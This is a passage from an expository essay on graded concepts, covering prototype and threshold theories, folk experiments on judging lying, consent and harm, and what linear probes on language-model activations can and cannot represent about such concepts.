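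In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, compared with two for the five least typical. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has a definition, even when they can't state it, because they think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

The pattern also held for pictures of objects such as cars, chairs and lamps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.94. Studies of everyday categories can only show correlations, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings and controlled how much the strings overlapped. People found strings with more overlap easier to learn, identified them faster and rated them as more typical. This is good evidence that overlapping properties make an item typical.

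The picture ratings are weaker evidence that membership is graded, because the scale doesn't distinguish an unusual member from a non-member. In the instructions, a 7 meant that the picture fitted the category very poorly "or is not a member at all".

### Better and worse odd numbers

*What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) repeated two of Rosch's experiments with categories such as fruit and sport, and added four that seem to have exact definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People gave graded ratings for all the categories. In both kinds of category, they also confirmed typical examples faster than less typical ones.

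In a third experiment, Armstrong and her colleagues first asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The participants judged that "odd number" was well defined, but then rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. Graded ratings therefore don't prove that a concept is graded. People may have both a definition and a separate, quicker way of recognising members, and the ratings may reflect the quicker way.

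Yes-or-no questions don't entirely avoid the difficulty. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), some educated adults classed 798 as an odd number, and people often rejected triangles with three unequal sides. Even some people who could state the full definitions made these errors. A sizeable minority also believed that 400 is more even than 798. Arithmetic shows that they were wrong and that "even" has a sharp boundary. We have no such independent check for "sport" or "lie", so a wavering answer could be a mistake about a sharp concept or a fair response to a vague one.

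Hampton accepts that typicality is no evidence against a definition, since a crime with an exact legal definition still has more and less typical cases. His case for graded membership depends on yes-or-no judgements. In his threshold model, people judge how similar an item is to the category by adding up its weighted features. As similarity increases, typicality keeps rising, but the probability that people call the item a member stays at 0 at first, climbs through a borderline region and then levels off at 1. Robins and penguins both have a probability of 1, although robins are more typical birds.

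In one version, the borderline region runs from similarity L to similarity H. An item with similarity S has a membership of 2[(S − L)/(H − L)]² in the lower half of the region and 1 − 2[(H − S)/(H − L)]² in the upper half. Membership is 0.125 a quarter of the way across, 0.5 halfway across, and 0.875 three-quarters of the way across.

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 students 540 pairs of items and categories and asked them, on two occasions, whether each item belonged to its category. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers aren't. They disagreed about items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers the second time. These disagreements and changes are better evidence of graded membership than typicality ratings are. Hampton found that an S-shaped curve fitted the data, but the model works less well for biological categories.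 People find whales more typical of fish than their membership judgements would suggest, and seahorses less typical. Hampton's explanation is that people defer to biology on membership but judge typicality by similarity.

### Combining graded concepts

A theory of graded concepts also has to explain phrases such as "pet fish". An obvious starting point is fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. It gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The value of "A and B" is the lower of the values of A and B, the value of "A or B" is the higher, and the value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A.

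Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith showed in 1981 that these rules give the wrong results. If "a tomato is a fruit" is 0.5 true, then so is "a tomato is not a fruit". The rules then give 0.5 to "a tomato is a fruit and not a fruit", though it is a contradiction and should get 0. They also give 0.5 to "a tomato is a fruit or not a fruit", which should get 1. The rules mishandle typicality too, because a guppy seems a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish, but the lower of two scores can't be higher than either one.

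Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, replied that most of these problems come from fuzzy logic, not from prototypes. They used supervaluation, which considers every acceptable way of drawing a sharp boundary. A statement is true if it holds for all the boundaries and false if it holds for none. Each boundary puts the tomato either inside "fruit" or outside it, so "a fruit and not a fruit" is always false. The degree of membership is the share of boundaries that include the case. If heights from 170 to 180 cm are borderline for "tall", a man who is 172 cm counts as tall for a fifth of the possible boundaries, so his degree is 0.2.

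Hampton objects that Kamp and Partee's account of membership replaces one vague boundary with two, because someone must now say where the borderline region starts and stops. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2012, people were no more consistent about which items were clear members than about which items were members. Fruits also don't come in an order the way heights do. Hampton argues that only similarity can explain why people accept tomatoes as fruit more readily than pumpkins, and Kamp and Partee's account leaves similarity out.

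Hampton keeps their central idea in a psychological form. A person judging a tomato at a given moment uses one cut-off, so the tomato can't be both in the category and out of it. This explains why the contradiction sounds false, but not why a single person can feel that a tomato is a borderline case. He answers that people also estimate how far other speakers would agree with them.

People's judgements don't always follow classical logic either. Hampton reports that 54% of one group called a lift a vehicle, while 82% of another group called it a machine that is also a vehicle. Similarly, 80% called a desk lamp furniture, but 74% of a different group called it a household appliance that is not furniture. He thinks people combine two concepts by pooling their properties and then dropping the ones that clash. For example, a pet fish has gills and an owner, but it isn't cuddly and doesn't live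 in the ocean.

With this process, even a contradiction can make sense. A "dwelling that is not a dwelling" might be an office where someone secretly sleeps, or a house that has always stood empty. Both are conflict cases, because each is either lived in or intended for living in, but not both. A rule that uses only the overall scores for two concepts can't detect this conflict. A detector for harmful deception would have the same problem if it only combined a score for harm with a score for deception. A text containing a white lie and, separately, instructions for making a poison could score highly on both without being a harmful deception.

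### What evidence would tell them apart

Since all four reasons can produce the same average, researchers must look at individual answers. One test is to ask the same people again. If people have sharp boundaries that differ from each other's, each person's answers should stay the same, whereas answers about vague cases should change. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, 17% of answers differed from the majority's and 12% changed after a month, so there was probably both disagreement and vagueness. Verheyen and colleagues repeated the test with 60 students and found that 16% of answers about fish, sports and tools changed. The eight items that never got inconsistent answers, such as goldfish and tennis, were all clear members. This suggests that the changes weren't just carelessness, which would have affected clear cases too.

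The order in which people accept items shows whether they differ in their cut-offs or their criteria. If everyone judges sports by exertion, a person with a strict cut-off might reject both hiking and darts, but nobody should accept darts and reject hiking. Verheyen and Storms asked 250 students to classify 24 items in each of eight categories. They fitted a model in which the chance that a person accepts an item depends on how far the item is above that person's cut-off. The model can also divide people into groups that order the items differently.

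One ordering was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture, so people seemed to differ only in their cut-offs. Sports, fish, tools and insects needed two orderings, and sciences needed three. For sports, the students split almost evenly: one group placed darts well above hiking, and the other did the reverse. The two orderings still had a correlation of 0.91, so an average over all the students would have looked reasonable while hiding a disagreement about a few items.

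One person's criteria can change too. When Verheyen and colleagues applied this model to students' repeated answers, 73% of the students switched groups for at least one of six categories. The researchers had chosen categories with two known groups, so the figure is probably too high for categories in general. But the result shows that people who change their answer haven't necessarily moved their cut-off.

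It is harder to tell several criteria from a single quantity. If everyone gives the criteria the same weights, the weighted sum puts all the cases in one order, just as a single quantity would. For example, the students shared one ordering of fruit, but Verheyen and Storms found that two separate bundles of attributes contributed to it. One included containing vitamins and needing sun, and the other being sweet and growing on trees.

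Researchers can separate the two by changing some properties while keeping others fixed. Hampton and colleagues did this in 2009 with descriptions of a building, gradually replacing the features of a church with those of an art gallery. The probability that people called it a church fell in a straight line, which suggests that they were adding up its features. But when the researchers mixed the features of two animals, people were reluctant to use either animal's name. Adding up properties may therefore explain how people apply some concepts but not others, so researchers would need conflict cases like the pupil's to test whether it explains "lie", "harm" and "consent".

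## How people judge lying, consent and harm

Coleman and Kay built their 1981 experiment around conflict cases. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of their three properties (falsity, the speaker's belief that the statement is false, and the intent to deceive). The pupil who turns out to be ill is one of the eight. After each story, people answered that the character lied, that the character didn't lie, or that they couldn't tell. They also said how sure they were that others would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the two answers into a score on the 1-to-7 scale that Adha later used.

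The score is therefore partly a prediction of how other people would judge the case. Someone who is sure the pupil lied but expects others to disagree might give only a 5.

Adha (2023), in *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*, lists the original English averages beside those from seven replications. The table below shows the English and Indonesian averages, and its last column shows the Indonesian averages predicted by a weighted sum.

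| Story | Properties present | English | Indonesian | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. A man who ate a cake says he didn't | false, believed false, meant to deceive | 6.96 | 6.89 | 6.5 |
| II. A player correctly says who moved a piece | none | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| III. A boy hides where he is going by naming a shop on the way, but the shop has moved | false, meant to deceive | 3.66 | 5.05 | 5.8 |
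| IV. The pupil says she is ill, and is | believed false, meant to deceive | 5.16 | 3.27 | 3.4 |
| V. A guest politely praises a dismal dinner | false, believed false | 4.70 | 5.25 | 5.1 |
| VI. A woman who met her ex-boyfriend last night says only that he has been ill, which is true | meant to deceive | 3.48 | 3.22 | 2.7 |
| VII. A nurse mixes up two patients' operations | false | 2.97 | 4.59 | 4.4 |
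| VIII. A man with match tickets phones in sick, and is | believed false | 4.61 | 1.63 | 2.0 |

In 19 pairs of these stories, one story has all the properties of the other and at least one more. *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a post on the Japanese history-of-English blog hellog〜英語史ブログ, quotes Coleman and Kay's results for these pairs. In all 19, most people gave the higher score to the story with more properties, and 18 of the differences were statistically significant. This is good evidence that each of the three properties makes a statement seem more like a lie.

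The other nine pairs show that the properties don't count equally. The man with the match tickets had only one of them, a belief that his statement was false, but he scored 4.61. The boy scored 3.66, though his statement was false and he meant to deceive. A simple count of properties, like Dowty's, would rank the boy higher. Coleman and Kay concluded that belief matters most to English speakers, followed by intent and then falsity.

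Most philosophers also give the most weight to what the speaker believes, but Adha describes a disagreement over whether lying requires an intent to deceive. Roy Sorensen, who thinks it doesn't, holds that people lie whenever they assert something they don't believe. On his view, a bald-faced lie, which is not meant to fool anyone, is still a lie.

### A weighted sum for "lie"

The Indonesian averages show how to estimate the weights in a cluster concept. The four stories with a false statement average 5.45, and the four with a true statement average 2.34. Falsity therefore adds about 3.1 points. The same calculation gives about 1.4 points for intent and 0.7 for belief. A story with none of the properties starts at about 1.3, so the formula is:

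score = 1.3 + 3.1 × false + 1.4 × meant to deceive + 0.7 × believed false

Each property is 1 if present and 0 if not. The pupil's statement is true, so her predicted score is 1.3 + 1.4 + 0.7 = 3.4, and the actual average was 3.27. Across the eight stories, the formula accounts for about 95% of the variance in the averages. For the English data, the weights are 2.6 for belief, 1.5 for intent and 1.0 for falsity, and the formula accounts for 93% of the variance.

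These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the formula uses four estimated numbers to fit only eight averages. Following Coleman and Kay, Adha also excluded the 18 of 120 people who gave the "wrong" answer to the cake story or the chess story, which pushes the averages for those two stories towards the ends of the scale. A formula that predicts averages well also may not describe how any one person decides.

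The errors suggest that the effects of the properties don't simply add together. In the Indonesian data, the cake story scores 1.84 points more than the boy's story, and the only listed difference is that the man believes his statement is false. But when the statement is true and meant to deceive, the same belief adds only 0.05 points. Belief seems to matter mainly when the other two properties are present, which fits these numbers better than Adha's conclusion that it may play no part in the Indonesian concept.

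The English averages also depart from a sum in that the step from one property to two is much smaller than the others. Stories with none, one, two and three of the properties average 1.1, 3.7, 4.5 and 7.0. This may be because all six stories with one or two properties are conflict cases, where people disagree or expect others to. Of 68 English speakers, 50 said that the pupil lied, 14 said that she didn't and 4 couldn't say. Her average would have been about 5.6 if everyone who took a side had been very sure, and about 5.1 if they had all been fairly sure. It was 5.16, so it comes mostly from people giving opposite answers rather than from people thinking she had partly lied.

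### The same stories in other languages

In the replications, Arabic, Spanish, Hungarian and Russian speakers gave most weight to belief, as English speakers did, while Mandarin speakers were closer to Indonesians. For the 81 people in the Mandarin study, the same calculation gives 2.2 points for falsity, 1.6 for intent and 0.7 for belief. Ratings of the nurse who made an honest mistake averaged 5.44 in Mandarin and 2.47 in Hungarian.

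The Mandarin averages also don't fit the inclusion pattern. The polite dinner guest scored 4.42, a point less than the nurse, although the guest's statement was false and he knew it. The guest's good manners may have counted in his favour, and the danger to the patient may have counted against the nurse. If so, people were judging by properties that aren't on Coleman and Kay's list. One Mandarin speaker's only comment was that the nurse should quit, and one Indonesian thought she had pretended to know the answer.

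It is also unclear whether speakers of different languages weigh one concept differently or apply different concepts. Adha notes that an Indonesian dictionary defines "bohong", the word in the Indonesian questionnaire, as not matching the actual thing. The Oxford learner's dictionary defines a lie by what the speaker knows. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a translated questionnaire, or from a model trained on many languages if they label its training texts with a single word.

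Judgments about lying also vary with age. Turri and Turri's *Lying, Fast and Slow* reviews developmental research suggesting that children between four and seven judge whether a statement is a lie almost entirely by whether it is true.

Critics said that Dowty never explained why his properties cluster, and the same question arises for lying. Sweetser (2012), in *The definition of lie*, looks for the answer in shared cultural models of how people exchange information. If listeners assume that people normally have good grounds for what they say, a false statement suggests that the speaker knew it was false, and so presumably meant to mislead. The three properties then occur together unless something unusual happens, such as a pupil unexpectedly falling ill.

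### Can a true statement be a lie?

Most English speakers called the pupil a liar even though she told the truth. In an earlier paper, *The Truth about Lying*, Turri and Turri argue that such answers depend on how researchers ask the question. They also criticise Coleman and Kay's study because its stories differed in more than the three properties and its participants knew its purpose.

The Turris tested small variations of one story. Federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, so he tells them she is at the grocery store, and she happens to be there. When people could answer only yes or no, 78% judged that Jacob lied or didn't tell the truth (the Turris used both questions and pooled the answers). When Jacob tried to be honest but got Mary's location wrong, only 8% did.

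The Turris then gave new participants four options. In the version where Jacob was dishonest but accidentally right, 88% chose "He tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie", and 5% said he succeeded. In a further experiment, 10% said that he actually lied and the rest that he only thought he had. When his statement was false, 90% said that he actually lied. The Turris concluded that a lie has to be false. They think people answer "yes" to the simple question because "no" would suggest that Jacob was being honest or did nothing wrong.

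In *Lying despite telling the truth*, Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann defend the usual view that a speaker only has to believe a statement is false for it to be a lie. They explain the Turris' results by how people interpret questions in conversation. Someone who reads that Jacob "failed" looks for what went wrong, which is that he didn't manage to say anything false. When Wiegmann and colleagues added to each option that his statement turned out to be true, 72% said he succeeded in telling a lie. They also described a man who makes a promise and then can't keep it. Most people answered that he tried but failed to make a promise, though he clearly made one. This is a strong reason not to take answers in the "tried but failed" format literally.

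The Turris responded with five more experiments in *Lying, Fast and Slow*. In the first, people judged dishonest statements as quickly as they could. They called 90% of the false ones lies but only 59% of the true ones, and took about a fifth of a second longer to judge the true ones. When a new group had to think for at least 30 seconds, the figures were almost the same, at 94% and 58%. Another group had to describe a dishonest statement in one word. When the statement was false, 58% used "lie" or a related word, compared with 20% when it was true. The wording of the options can't explain this difference, because nobody had mentioned lying to this group.

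Another of the five experiments varied the answers that people could choose from. In its story, Karen tells her neighbour that her children didn't swim in his pool. She thinks they did, but they didn't. When people could choose only between saying that Karen lied and saying that she didn't, 67% said that she lied. When the options were that she thinks she lied and did, or that she thinks she lied but didn't, only 26% said that she actually lied. But 266 later participants who chose "thinks she lied but did not actually lie" then had to say how they or a researcher would classify that answer, and 58% picked "Karen did lie". In another test, 82% agreed that she lied although her statement was factually true.

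Most English speakers seem willing to call a dishonest but true statement a lie, though fewer do so than when the statement is false. A cluster concept in which falsity counts but is not required would produce this result. Turri and Turri now think this may be the best supported account. They compare falsity in lies to flight in birds, which is typical but missing in penguins. They also consider that "lie" may have two meanings, one that requires falsity and one that doesn't, but admit that this is hard to distinguish from a single flexible concept.

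"Lie" clearly shows two of the four reasons a concept can look graded. It has several criteria, and people differ in how they weigh them. The experiments provide less evidence about vagueness because they mostly didn't retest people on the same case. They also treated belief as all or nothing, although a speaker can be 60% confident that a statement is false.

The dispute over falsity also affects what a lie detector could measure. Turri and Turri point out that a brain scan might one day show that a man believes his associate is in Paris, but not whether the associate is there. They suggest calling such devices dishonesty detectors. A probe on a language model's activations has the same limit, because it can at best detect what the model represents as true.

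### Consent

According to Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent*, the standard definition of consent in philosophy and law requires a person to agree knowingly, competently and freely. This gives four candidate properties: agreement, knowledge, capacity and freedom. Fraud undermines knowledge, drunkenness or dementia undermines capacity, and threats undermine freedom. The standard definition requires all four, so someone tricked into agreeing hasn't validly consented.

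Sommers found that most Americans think a person can consent to sex even when deceived. In one story, Ellen makes clear that she won't sleep with married men. Frank, who is married, tells her he is single, and she agrees to sleep with him. A hundred people rated whether she consented on a slider from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much), and the average was 77.

The average consent rating was 77, but 32% of people gave the maximum of 100 and only 12% gave less than 50, so the average alone doesn't show that people saw the consent as real but imperfect. They still rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness. Stories about surgery, police searches, medical research and the sale of a house with termites produced similar results.

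Opinion was more divided when a man lied about having HIV and passed it on to the woman. The average was 49, with a standard deviation of 42. The largest possible standard deviation on this scale is about 50, which would require half the people to answer 0 and half to answer 100. The average is near the middle mostly because confident answers at opposite ends of the scale balance out.

Sommers tested whether people use "consent" to mean only saying yes by comparing deception with other ways of getting agreement. On a 7-point scale, people rated a woman's consent at 5.5 when a man lied about being married, 3.9 when he got her very drunk and 3.2 when he threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret. The woman agreed in all three stories, so freedom and capacity evidently matter to people as well as agreement. Other participants read about a surgeon who performed an operation that the patient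 had refused to pay for. They thought she had consented if the surgeon had falsely said that insurance would cover it, but not if he operated without asking while she was under anaesthetic for something else. They also thought the surgeon who lied deserved less punishment than the one who didn't ask.

People think some lies do defeat consent. When a man pretended to be his twin brother to sleep with the brother's girlfriend, the average consent rating fell to 26 out of 100. This may be because people care about how much the truth mattered to the person deceived, or about whether the lie changed what kind of act it was.

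Sommers wrote stories for which these explanations predict different answers. In one, Brett volunteers for a demonstration in front of medical students because he wants to be useful, and he doesn't much mind which part of his body the professor examines. In one version, the professor lies about whether the students will learn anything. In the other, he says he will examine Brett's abdomen and then examines his ears. People thought the lie about the body part undermined Brett's consent more, although they also thought it mattered less to him. Stories about a tattoo and a purchase gave the same result, with 604 people in all.

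"Knowledge" is therefore too broad a component of the everyday concept of consent. People seem to require knowledge of an act's essential features and to care much less about the rest. But calling a feature essential explains little if the only evidence is that lying about it defeats consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looks for independent evidence in how people describe actions. A test based on the word "by", as in "she lit the room by flipping a switch", predicted judgements of consent, but a test based on what someone was "basically doing" didn't.

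Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, argue instead that the deceived person gives valid consent, but not to the act that takes place. A man who secretly removes a condom does something his partner never agreed to, whereas someone who tells a white lie does not. On this view, what a person consented to matters, rather than how much consent they gave. A detector that scored a conversation for "consent" would miss the difference between the two cases unless it also recorded the act.

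### Does consent come in degrees?

The legal scholar Tom W. Bell argued in 2010 that consent comes in degrees. Express consent, such as a signature, is at the top of his scale. Implied consent, such as ordering a meal and so accepting the bill, is weaker. Hypothetical consent is weaker still, as when doctors treating an unconscious patient may have only the assumption that the patient would have agreed. Refusals form a matching scale on the other side. Bell's scale grades only whether and how someone agreed, not how free, informed or sober they were.

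The argument for treating consent as all-or-nothing is that it determines whether an act is permitted. Sommers quotes the legal theorist Heidi Hurd's remark that "consent turns a trespass into a dinner party". A visitor either has permission to be in the house or doesn't, and a surgeon can't respond to partial consent by making part of an incision. On this view, understanding, pressure and mental capacity all vary by degree, but valid consent begins at a cut-off. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed in 1989 that the cut-off for capacity should depend on the risk, so that each decision still gets a yes-or-no answer but a person might be competent to accept a blood test and not to refuse a life-saving operation.

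Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, provide some support for a capacity-based cut-off. They found that people's judgements of valid consent depend on whether a person has the capacity to decide autonomously, not on whether the person uses it. For example, people judge that someone who agreed on a whim still consented if they could have thought the decision through. This could also help explain why Ellen's consent counts, since Frank misled her but left her ability to decide intact.

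A weighted sum suits consent less well than it suits lying. If each of the four properties has a weight of 1, a sober, well-informed adult who is under no threat but hasn't agreed to anything scores 3 out of 4, despite having given no consent. Multiplying the properties avoids this problem, because a zero for agreement makes the score zero. A sum with a cut-off of 4 would also give the right verdict, but scores below the cut-off wouldn't measure partial consent. Sommers didn't test all 16 combinations of the four properties, so we can't tell from her results which formula people's judgements follow.

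The best-supported kind of gradedness for consent is disagreement about the criteria, as in the HIV story. Drunkenness and pressure also vary in degree, and people may well be unsure how much of either is too much for valid consent. The claim that valid consent itself can be partial is a separate one, and the high ratings for Ellen don't show that it is true.

### Harm

Philosophers have no standard definition of harm. The most common proposal is that an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. But if an assassin kills a man whom a second assassin was about to kill in the same way, the victim is no worse off than he would have been, and the first assassin surely harmed him. The proposal also seems to count some things as harm that aren't. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is worse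 off than if Batman had given him the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him.

On another account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they were before. This handles the case of the assassins, but implies that someone who hides a sick person's medicine does no harm if the patient gets no worse. A third account, which Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman have defended in different forms, drops the comparison and counts an event as harmful if it causes a bad state such as pain or injury. In Shiffrin's example, a rich man drops gold from a plane as a gift to the people below, and a piece breaks someone's arm. On this account, the injured man is harmed even if he is better off overall. But the account can't easily classify a loss as a harm if it doesn't end in a bad state, as when a drug reduces a brilliant pianist to an average one.

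Bradley concluded that philosophers should stop using the concept of harm. A cluster view would instead treat the three accounts of harm as component properties. Being worse off than before, being worse off than otherwise and being in a bad state usually go together, as they do when someone breaks a leg in a fall. In the philosophers' counterexamples, some of these properties are present and others are absent. The cluster view would predict middling judgements about such cases, but would need data like Coleman and Kay's to support it.

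In 2018, the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argued that people judge acts against a template of harm in which an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable victim. The better an act fits the template, the more harmful and immoral it seems. An adult who deliberately hits a child fits it closely, while a storm that floods a field fits it poorly because there is no intention and no obvious victim.

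The template closely resembles Dowty's proto-roles in that its agent has volition and causes something, and its patient undergoes a change. But Dowty treats sentience as making a participant more like an agent, while Schein and Gray treat the ability to suffer as what makes someone a good example of a patient. "Agent" and "patient" are therefore different sets of properties in grammar and in moral psychology, and a direction that represents one set need not represent the other.

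Critics of Schein and Gray point to wrongs without victims. Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception. Many condemned it but couldn't say whom it harmed. Gray and colleagues answered in 2014 that people see victims in such cases anyway, especially when they have to respond quickly. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since people could be reporting harm because they already think the act is wrong. In 2022, Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow raised the converse problem of harms that people don't condemn. A new bakery that puts an older one out of business harms the older one's owner, but few people would call that immoral.

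People may thus call something "harm" because it is morally wrong or because it does damage, and a set of texts that people have labelled "harmful" may mix the two. Damage also varies in amount, from a bruise to a death, while nothing in Coleman and Kay's stories varies in this way. Harm is therefore graded in three ways: it depends on a quantity, it has several criteria, and people disagree about which criteria count.

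People's cut-offs for harm may also have moved over time. Nick Haslam argued in 2016 that psychologists had widened the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice since about the 1970s. In this "concept creep", the concepts spread "vertically" to milder cases and "horizontally" to new kinds of case. Early researchers on bullying, for instance, studied children who repeatedly and deliberately hurt a weaker child. Later researchers extended the word to workplaces and the internet, and some relaxed the requirements of repetition, intent or unequal power. Vertical creep is like lowering the cut-off for the weighted sum, and horizontal creep is like changing the properties or their weights.

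Haslam's evidence came mainly from academic psychology, which needn't match everyday speech. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment that suggests one way ordinary judgements could shift. They showed people hundreds of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, when clearly threatening faces or clearly unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to judge milder ones as threatening or unethical.

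## What a single direction can represent

In the experiments on lying, a weighted sum of three properties came close to people's average ratings. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's activation. If the activation encodes each property linearly, the probe can compute the weighted sum of the properties too, so a concept that comes in degrees is no harder for it to capture than one with a strict definition. A working probe therefore doesn't show whether the concept is graded or strictly defined.

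### Adding up probes

Suppose researchers have a linear probe for each component property of a concept, and each probe's score equals the degree to which a case has that property:

p₁ = w₁·x + b₁

p₂ = w₂·x + b₂

p₃ = w₃·x + b₃

Call the weights that people give the properties a₁, a₂ and a₃, to keep them apart from the probes' own weights. Putting the probes into the cluster formula, score = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃, gives:

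score = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃)·x + (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃)

The first bracket is a direction and the second is a constant, so the whole expression is another linear probe. This works for any weights and any number of properties, and the properties can vary by degree. If a speaker is 60% sure that a statement is false, disbelief can count as 0.6. Small errors in the probes cause only small errors in the total. With the Indonesian weights for lying (3.1, 1.4 and 0.7), an error of at most 0.1 in each property changes the total by at most 0.52 points on the seven-point scale.

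Training a probe on people's ratings of lies can find the combined direction without any information about the components, so researchers don't have to do this addition by hand.

The English weights give a different direction. If the three property directions are equally long and at right angles to each other, the English and Indonesian directions for "lie" are about 50 degrees apart. Both probes would work on the same activations, and so would a probe for an invented word with randomly chosen weights. A good probe for "lie" therefore doesn't show that the model stores lying as one unit or uses the label at all.

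### What it takes to read a property

The derivation works only if each probe returns its property's value, and a probe can classify cases correctly without doing that. Suppose a positive score means a property is present. One case has only property A, with scores of 10, −1 and −1 for A, B and C. Another has A and B but not C, with scores of 1, 1 and −10. Each probe classifies both cases correctly, but the scores add up to 8 for the case with one property and −8 for the case with two.

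*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes between a boundary that separates the cases and a consistent direction for the concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between how a model stores a feature and how a probe reads it.

A linear probe can fail because of how a model stores a property, as well as because researchers chose an unsuitable label. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap and a probe for one feature picks up others. In its smallest example, two independent yes-or-no features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are. A simple nonlinear rule (the first feature is on if h is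 positive, the second if h is negative) is wrong only when both are on. If each feature is on 1% of the time, this rule explains about 99% of the variance.

When both features are on, h is 0, the same as when neither is on. This is a bad way to store the component properties of a cluster concept, because they usually occur together. A model would probably keep such properties further apart if the difference helps it predict text, but this is a guess about training that no one has derived.

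Shi and colleagues also sort claims about features into six levels, which refine the distinction between reading a concept, finding its direction and showing that the direction drives behaviour. A good probe supports claims only up to the second level, that a stated kind of decoder can read the feature accurately. People who say that a model "has a lie feature" usually mean at least the third, that researchers have identified the feature's own direction. The sixth requires researchers to predict effects that they didn't use to build the explanation.

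### Two properties out of three

A concept might apply whenever a case has at least two of the properties A, B and C, each of which is either present or absent. The eight possible cases are the corners of a cube, where 110 is the case with A and B but not C. The concept covers 110, 101, 011 and 111. A + B + C is 2 or 3 at these corners and 0 or 1 at the others, so a cut-off of 1.5 separates them. This cut-off is a plane through the cube with 111 and its three neighbours on one side.

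Now suppose researchers have a separate unit for each property, such as three SAE features, and try to define the concept by which of them are active:

| Rule | Cases it accepts | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C is above 1.5 | 110, 101, 011, 111 | none |
| All three units are active | 111 | misses 110, 101 and 011 |
| At least one unit is active | all except 000 | wrongly accepts 100, 010 and 001 |

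If the properties are those of lying, the second rule includes the man who ate the cake but wrongly excludes the pupil, the polite guest and the boy. The third rule also includes the nurse who made an honest mistake. These rules fail because of how they combine the units. A single ReLU unit with the direction A + B + C and a constant of −1.5 would be active in exactly the right cases.

The sum can separate the cases without reproducing the verdict. The weighted sum that best fits labels of 0 and 1 on the eight corners is ½(A + B + C) − ¼, which gives 0.25 for one property, 0.75 for two and 1.25 for three. With a cut-off of 0.5 it classifies every case correctly, but it explains only 75% of the variance in the labels, because it can't level off once a case has two properties. So if a probe gave nearly the same score to cases with two and three properties, that would be some evidence that the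 model had computed the verdict, or something close to it, as a separate feature.

A direction also ranks examples without setting a boundary. Cut-offs of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on A + B + C turn the same direction into tests for "at least one", "at least two" and "all three", and nothing about the direction favours one cut-off over the others. A trained probe has a cut-off, set by its constant b, but b depends on the labels and the mix of examples in the training data.

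The score is also not a degree of membership, because the corner 111 scores higher than 110 even though both fall under the concept. In this respect, a probe's score is more like typicality than membership in Hampton's threshold model. An S-shaped curve could convert the score into a degree of membership, but researchers would have to learn from people's judgements where the curve should rise.

### A concept that no weighted sum can separate

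Some concepts depend on particular combinations of properties. Consider a simplified rule for consent to medical treatment, with four properties:

- A: the patient is an adult;
- B: the patient agrees;
- C: a parent agrees;
- D: the patient is a child.

Consent is valid if (A and B) or (C and D). Suppose a weighted sum with weights a, b, c and d and a cut-off t could follow this rule. It would have to satisfy four inequalities:

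a + b ≥ t (an adult who agrees)

c + d ≥ t (a child whose parent agrees)

a + c < t (an adult whose parent agrees)

b + d < t (a child who agrees without a parent)

Adding the first two inequalities gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2t, and adding the last two gives a + b + c + d < 2t. They can't both be true, so no weights work, not even negative ones. The parent's agreement matters only if the patient is a child, but a weighted sum has to give it the same weight in every case.

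A linear probe can still score well on such a concept. If the four properties could occur in any combination, there would be 16 cases. A probe with weights of 1, 1, 2 and 2 and a cut-off of 4 classifies 15 of them correctly and misses only the case with A and B alone. It could therefore reach 94% accuracy on a test that includes each case equally often, while always misclassifying the agreeing adult, the most common case in a hospital.

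The Othello model that Lee and colleagues describe seems to be an example. A piece is black if it belongs to the player whose turn it is and that player is playing black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the opponent is playing black. This has the same form as the consent rule. A model could store who owns each piece and which colour is to move along two separate directions, but a piece's colour would still not be a weighted sum of the two. That would explain why linear probes classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" much more accurately than as "black" or "white".

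A network can solve this problem by computing the combinations as new features. If each property is 0 or 1, a unit that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) outputs 1 when A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. A second unit computes ReLU(C + D − 1). The two outputs add up to at least 1 exactly when consent is valid, so a linear probe that fails at one layer can succeed at the next. These units also handle partial properties to some extent. If A and B are both present to degree 0.8, the first unit outputs 0.6.

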